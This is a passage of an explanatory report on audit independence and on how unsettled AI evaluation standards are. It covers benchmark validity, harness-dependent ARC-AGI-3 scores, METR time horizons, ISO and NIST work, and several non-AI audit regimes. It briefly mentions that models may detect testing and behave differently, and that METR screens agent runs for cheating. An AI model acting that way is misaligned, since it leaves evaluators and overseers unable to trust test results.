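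The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, but many remained over the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

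The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, and in over 70 percent of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Honest auditing reduces pollution only to the extent that the regulator acts on the results.

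Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that the gains might shrink over time if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Why the numeric limits still mattered

The numeric limits let someone else repeat an auditor's measurement and discover a false reading, but they did not make the auditors honest. If anything, a dishonest auditor could learn from the limits which number to write down. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has about an 89 percent chance of being rechecked at least once.

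The bonuses also depended on numbers. The researchers ranked the auditors by averaging the differences between each auditor's readings and the rechecks, after adjusting for how much each pollutant normally varied. They could not have calculated these differences if the law had only required an "appropriate" level of pollution.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at these plants when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them separately from the other changes.

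Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforced one another. Higher fees without rechecking would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Rechecking alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire.

### Factory auditors

Clothing and electronics brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009.

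The auditors answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether aisles or exits were blocked. The researchers used only the types of violation that the company said its auditors interpreted the same way everywhere. They also compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, should not distort the results.

When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations than when the brand paid. They reported 4 percent fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit, so these differences are about 0.6 and 0.3 of a violation.

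The auditors' training and the make-up of the team mattered too. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Mixed-gender teams reported about 7 percent more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams reported about 5 percent more. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less.

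This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because no one assigned the auditors or the method of payment at random. The auditing company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, and the brands usually decided who paid, which makes some other explanations less likely. But the researchers had no independent recheck, so they couldn't tell whether a team that reported more violations was more accurate or quicker to record minor faults.

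The 8 percent is also not comparable with the 80 percent reduction in Gujarat, because it measures a change in reported violations, not in false reports. The auditing company still had a reputation to protect among the brands when factories paid, and no one randomly assigned who paid or rechecked the audits. In both studies, though, auditors who applied fairly specific criteria reported fewer problems when the audited company paid.

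A clear rule also fails if the auditor does not inspect properly. According to Short and colleagues, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan in 2012 against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Some could not escape because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred, both plain violations of the standard.

Short and colleagues cite studies that found auditors were more lax when they faced more competition or could sell other services to their clients.

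### Paying for independence

A regulator can avoid much of this conflict if it audits companies itself or appoints private auditors. Stein and colleagues point out that both options have drawbacks. Public bodies cannot expand as quickly as a private market, and their officials may hope to work for the companies they audit. Appointing private auditors takes time, and the auditors may still sell consulting services to the same companies. Outside auditors also tend to know less about the product than its maker does and may have trouble getting the information they need.

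In 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. India has since adopted one of the main features of their experiment. In August 2025 its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. The rules also forbid auditors from checking their own earlier work or having a financial interest in a project they audit.

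India's Environment Audit Rules, 2025 leave audit fees to later guidelines, so they do not guarantee payment from a central fund. One clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government officer's, the officer's report prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

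The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI, with accredited auditors, pooled fees and neutral assignment. These measures would give auditors less reason to please developers. But to catch careless or dishonest auditors the way the Gujarat experiment did, the clearinghouse would also need tests that a second auditor could repeat with the same result.

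## How unsettled the standards for testing AI are

There are still few tests for AI models that a second auditor could repeat and get the same result. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Auditors can choose from hundreds of published benchmarks, but they run into five faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

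- Experts have not agreed on the property to measure.
- The test measures something other than the property it is named after.
- The result changes with the set-up.
- Nobody has agreed what score counts as passing.
- The product changes faster than the test.

The FCC's test for stray radio emissions measures a defined quantity by a set procedure and compares it with a numeric limit. Radios also don't change radically in the time a committee takes to draft the standard.

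### No agreed property to measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then dropped the papers that did not fit the review and answered 21 questions about each remaining paper, such as how it defined what it measured and how it scored the answers.

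About 78 percent of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested, because experts use several rival definitions or have no clear one. Therefore, only about 41 percent of the benchmarks measured something with a widely agreed definition.

Benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, have often relied on contested definitions, such as that of harmlessness. If a user asks how to open a locked door without the key, one tester may mark a helpful answer as harmful, while another may mark a refusal as a failure to help someone locked out of their flat. The testers have different ideas of what harm is, so more careful scoring would not settle their disagreement.

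Other properties combine several abilities. To act as an agent, for example, a model must recognise what the user wants and produce output in the right format, among other things. Two benchmarks that weight these abilities differently may rank the same models in different orders, even if both testers did their work well.

The review's percentages are approximate because its reviewers agreed only moderately. When two people separately assessed a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review also covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not the private tests that companies and governments run before a model's release. It is therefore better evidence about the published tests available to auditors than about the quality of any particular audit.

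### Tests that measure something else

Even when experts agree on a property, a test may not measure it. A test that does has what researchers call construct validity. Only 53 percent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark.

One example is AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Formatting can also distort a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured output, such as JSON, so a model could produce the right answer and still fail because it misplaced a bracket. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

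Auditors can check validity by comparing tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The scores should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities. This check is useful, but tests can agree because they share a flaw. For example, four mathematics benchmarks might all reward a model for having memorised the same contest problems.

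Comparing test results with real work is a harder check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
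3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the agent works for two hours or can do half of what an employee does in that time. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

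Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, his estimated horizons for comparable models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he estimated the horizons from a more general index of capability rather than METR's direct measurements. But METR's own caveats also suggest that a time horizon can be a fair measure of self-contained software tasks and still be a poor guide to office work.

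Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Results that change with the set-up

Most tests of an AI model require a harness, the software that gives the model each task, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can access. Two laboratories that test the same model with different harnesses can get very different results.

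ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a clear example. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them off the internet so that developers can't train models on them.

ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

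In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapted harness, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar gap for the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's models |
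|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and loses to it on the adapted one. (The 79 percent comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7 percent without naming the harness, but it is almost certainly the adapted one.)

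Users can choose how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra does before it acts, and this setting also affects its score. On the standard harness, the model scored from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2 percent, twice its score at the low setting. With the adapted harness, the model scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting.

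OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed in August 2026 about how to run the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the test again with its own features and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that a common interface without developers' own settings makes the comparison fair.

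Both arguments are reasonable, because the standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted one is closer to what a customer gets from the developer's own service. Comparing results across the two harnesses is misleading, however. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised comparisons of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. On the same standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

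Under the FCC's rules, testers look for a device's strongest emission, and a standard for AI could likewise require them to look for the highest score from any reasonable set-up. But a radio on a turntable has only so many positions, while a tester could go on improving a harness for months. The standard would therefore have to specify how many set-ups to try and how much to spend on each.

METR makes these choices case by case. Its staff pick a harness for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, and adjust it to prevent spurious failures. They also look for runs in which the agent cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. This probably gives a better picture of what the model can do than a fixed procedure would, but another competent laboratory could make different choices and get a different score.

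### Variation from one run to the next

An AI agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each task six times. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a test has 99 tasks in those proportions, and the agent has an even chance on each of the 33 uncertain ones. Its score would then vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 3 tasks:

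√(33 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.9

Repeated runs would average out most of this variation, but not the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, because that gap comes from a choice the testers made.

Many benchmarks do not report even the easier kind of uncertainty. Only 16 percent of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. ARC Prize uses a single run rather than averaging scores. Its policy also limits the cost of a run on the hidden games to $10,000, yet the published costs for GPT-6 Astra ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000. A second laboratory following the written policy could not have reproduced those runs.

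### What a certifier could sign

If OpenAI asked a certification body for a certificate based on GPT-6.2 Astra's results, the body could truthfully sign a statement that on a certain date this version of the model, at a stated reasoning setting and with the standard harness, scored 70.3 percent in one run on ARC Prize's hidden games. It could sign a similar statement about the 100 percent score. Both statements would report test results, but to issue a certificate the body would also need a requirement to compare those results with, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't set one.

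ARC Prize's "Verified" badge comes close to such a statement. It confirms a score, and developers may display it only next to that score. The foundation has safeguards similar to those of a certification body. It discloses its donors, which include AI companies, and gives them no say over testing. Staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing its models or publishing their results, and an outside academic panel reviews the methods. But the badge does not mean that a model is safe or suitable for a particular job, and ARC Prize says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model has human-level general intelligence.

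A pass mark is meaningless until someone specifies the test set-up. If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring 80 percent or more, GPT-6.2 Astra would need them with the adapted harness but not with the standard one, so its developer would want the standard one. If a customer instead refused to buy any model scoring below 80 percent, the developer would want the adapted harness. For a safety limit, the set-up should probably be at least as good as what users and attackers can get, since a weak harness would hide abilities that the model has in practice.

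ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on unfamiliar puzzles and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels. The comparison helps readers interpret the model's score, but it does not show whether the model is safe to release. To set a pass mark for safety, at the human median or anywhere else, someone would need evidence linking scores to harm and would then have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

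### A product that changes faster than its test

A certificate for a kettle stays useful because the factory keeps making the same kettle. ARC Prize's results page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A certificate that covered only the version the laboratory tested would have been out of date within weeks.

Retesting each version of an AI system is feasible if a good test exists. METR says measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. But tests also become less useful over time. ARC Prize plans to publish a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, partly because hidden tasks may leak when it sends them to developers' servers. Each new version of the benchmark makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

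On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Three years is a common time for writing a standard. If the current rate lasted, that period would hold ten doublings:

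36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If a model had a 27-hour horizon at the start, its successors three years later would have horizons of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time human work. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, and nobody could measure such a horizon with today's tasks. But even if each doubling took twice as long, horizons would double five times in three years, a 32-fold increase. A committee that chose test tasks in its first year would probably find them far too easy by the time it published. The aviation committee drafting a standard for machine learning has been at work since 2019.

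Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people 8 hours or less. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were solving most of it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

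Estimates for a single model can be very uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the expanded set.

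More measurements would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Work that depends on judgement is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For such tasks, an auditor testing whether a model can do research has to rely on experts' ratings, with no answer key to check them against.

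### How solid the time-horizon figures are

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

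The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR noted that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks, so the new set measured a slightly different trend.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

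A rough doubling time is enough for someone planning how often to revise a standard, and the evidence for rapid growth is strong. But a certifier needs the figure for a particular model. If the pass mark were 16 hours, they could not tell from the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 whether the model was above or below it.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC have published

The American standards agency NIST is working on the more technical of these faults, mainly through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Early in 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft guide's practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments until 31 March. Princeton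 researchers urged NIST to draw on their work on whether AI agents perform reliably (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores and estimate how difficult each question is. If one AI model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly and another answers 73 percent, an evaluator could use this approach to judge whether the 3-point gap would likely persist with other questions of the same kind, but not whether the questions measure the right thing.

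NIST also launched a testing programme, AITE, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme tests models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that handle images as well as text. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from people who carry out evaluations and from business managers and procurement specialists who use evaluation reports.

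Governments are trying to agree on methods too. In December 2025, CAISI hosted NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, in San Diego, and NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. The network published a best-practice document in July 2026, but the document excludes tests of AI agents and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses (NAAIMES, 2026). It also leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, so an auditor could follow the document exactly and still not know whether the model had passed.

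ISO/IEC has published several documents on testing AI. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories. For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, it helps testers calculate the rates of missed fractures and false alarms consistently, but it doesn't set how many missed fractures are acceptable. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes mathematical methods for checking the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) applies existing software testing standards to AI. The better-known ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not how a model performs.

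These documents should make results easier to repeat and compare. They help much less with deciding which properties matter or what score is good enough, and better statistics can't settle those questions.

### Where standards are more mature

Some checks on AI companies are already fairly standardised. The table compares several types of audit.

| Type of check | What competent auditors could agree on now | What remains unsettled |
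|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Whether access limits and activity logs exist and work | How much protection a powerful model needs |
| Documentation | Whether a report describes the set-up, scoring and number of runs | Whether the test was a good one |
| Benchmark with an answer key | The score with a fixed set-up | What the score predicts and what counts as passing |
| Long tasks for AI agents | Whether the agent completed a checkable task | Which harness to use and how to measure very long tasks |
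| Red-teaming | Whether a particular attack worked | How much searching is enough |

Security auditors can build on decades of work in other industries. Accredited bodies can already certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An auditor can check whether an AI company restricts who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removes access when an employee leaves, without needing to understand how the model works. But a company may need much stronger protection against a foreign intelligence service than against an ordinary thief, and a general security certificate doesn't specify how much protection it needs.

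METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions two recent standards, STREAM for reporting evaluations and AEF-1 for third-party evaluations. Documentation is easy to check consistently, since two auditors reading the same report should usually agree on whether it names the test harness and gives the number of runs. But a developer could still pass by fully describing a poor test.

Automated benchmarks are the most standardised of the tests that examine the model itself. About 81 percent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues scored at least some answers by exact matching, which leaves the scorer little discretion. ARC Prize publishes its testing software, the settings for each model and replays of individual games. Another laboratory with access to the same model version and the hidden games could repeat the test and catch a false score.

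## What auditors certify when there is no product standard

Most AI products have no pass mark, so a test score does not show whether a product is good enough, even if another laboratory can reproduce the score. Lawmakers and buyers want certificates and audit reports anyway, so auditors examine something else, such as a company's procedures or its compliance with a broadly worded law.

| What the auditor examines | Example | What a good result means | What remains open |
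|---|---|---|---|
| The company's procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | How well any particular AI system works |
| Statistics that a law asks for | New York City's bias audits | Someone calculated the figures | Whether the figures are acceptable |
| Compliance with broad legal duties | Audits of large online platforms in the EU | The platform met the duty as the auditor, or the platform itself, understood it | Whether the regulator would agree |
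| Criteria from a private company | AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents | The agent met those criteria when someone tested it | Whether they are the right criteria |

### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation first decides which of its activities to include. It then writes an AI policy, assesses the risks, considers how its AI could affect people and society, and chooses controls to deal with the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and information for users, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct mistakes.

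The certification body reads the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It comes back at least once a year and repeats the full audit every three years.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. It decides that the software may miss up to 8 percent of them, tests every new version on 500 images and holds back any version that misses more. An auditor can confirm all of this and recommend a certificate. A competitor with a limit of 2 percent can get the same certificate. A hospital can learn from the certificates that both companies have a limit and check against it, but not which product misses fewer fractures.

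A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. According to ISO (2025), it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) presents competence criteria for certifiers' staff as necessary because the market is new. These rules should make auditors better qualified and more consistent, but they don't set a limit on missed fractures either.

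The rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 came out 19 months after the standard itself, and some companies were certified in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified by Schellman, a certification body accredited in the United States.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In September 2025 UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, reported that seven certifiers, including Schellman and a BSI company, were close to completing its assessment for ISO/IEC 42001, and another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS was observing certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. The EU is preparing a different quality-management standard to support its AI Act.

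### The PIP breast implants

A manufacturer can pass audits of its procedures for a decade while selling a dangerous product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

PIP had chosen a route to the CE mark in which a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, assessed its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

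Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using approved silicone. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret EU law, which it did in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

The law required a notified body to audit the quality system, visit the factory, examine the product's design file and carry out periodic inspections. It also allowed the notified body to arrive unannounced, ask for tests and demand any records it needed. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to use these extra powers, but if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

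The court also found that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but it left the question of when patients could claim compensation from them to each country's law.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

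The European Commission had already responded to the scandal in 2013 by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced visits, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* notes. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made these visits compulsory at least once every five years.

Anyone who analysed PIP's silicone or compared its purchases with its production could have found the fraud, so the case does not show that the product requirements were vague. An AI company's auditor may have no equivalent test, and a bad product made under good procedures could go undetected even longer. However, PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, and audits of procedures are better suited to catching honest companies that have become careless.

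### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate statistics but sets no limit that the results must meet. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

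For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each share by the highest share to get that group's impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not adopt that threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with the city's law, although it might then be sued under other laws.

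Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If two employers use the same software, only the one that gives the software's score more weight may need an audit.

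For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The share among all employers could be higher, because employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them.

Even the formula for the impact ratio left room for disagreement. By definition the ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of a very small group, 50 percent of a second group and 40 percent of a third. If the auditor compares everyone with the small group, the lowest impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, which is below the usual threshold of 0.8. If the auditor leaves that group out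 because it is so small, the lowest ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which meets the threshold.

Missing data can matter just as much. In 83 percent of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio for women would be (45 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.5 = 0.75 if the tool rejected them all, or (65 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.5 = 1.08 if it selected them all.

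Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the unlikely worst case, where all of these applicants belonged to one group, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

The law allows test data when there is too little real data, and some auditors used no data from real applicants at all. Some of these audits relied on scores from a random-number generator, so they would have produced similar results for any tool, fair or unfair.

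The city's own checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller's office also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

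Part of the gap between 1 and 17 is therefore due to careless work, which a better standard would not have fixed. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Their duties range from simple ones, such as keeping certain documents, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to children, public health or elections.

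*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) contrasts these audits with financial ones, which follow standards that developed over decades. Even so, the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in 2024.

The law left auditors to set the criteria for judging compliance. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that they were reluctant to do so. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's own definitions where available. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

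Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves, even if this makes their verdicts more subjective, because disagreements among auditors could help regulators and others work out what the duties mean. That is a reasonable way to develop criteria, but until it succeeds, the verdict on a platform would depend heavily on which auditor it chose.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of four social media platforms and found that auditors used different methods to check the same duties.

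| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are minors "with reasonable certainty" | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
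| Do not use sensitive personal data to target ads | Checked that advertisers could not choose such data | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether TikTok blocked ads with banned keywords |

TikTok received negative verdicts where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. An auditor that looks harder or reports more candidly may therefore make its client look worse. The study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests.

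EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platform's algorithms. A reader who saw only the positive verdict on recommendations could easily miss this.

### Verdicts in the first two years

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the verdicts on individual duties and on the platforms as a whole.

| Verdict | Duties, 2024 | Duties, 2025 | Whole platforms, 2025 |
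|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% | 1 |
| Negative | 11% | 6% | 19 |
| No overall verdict | – | – | 2 |

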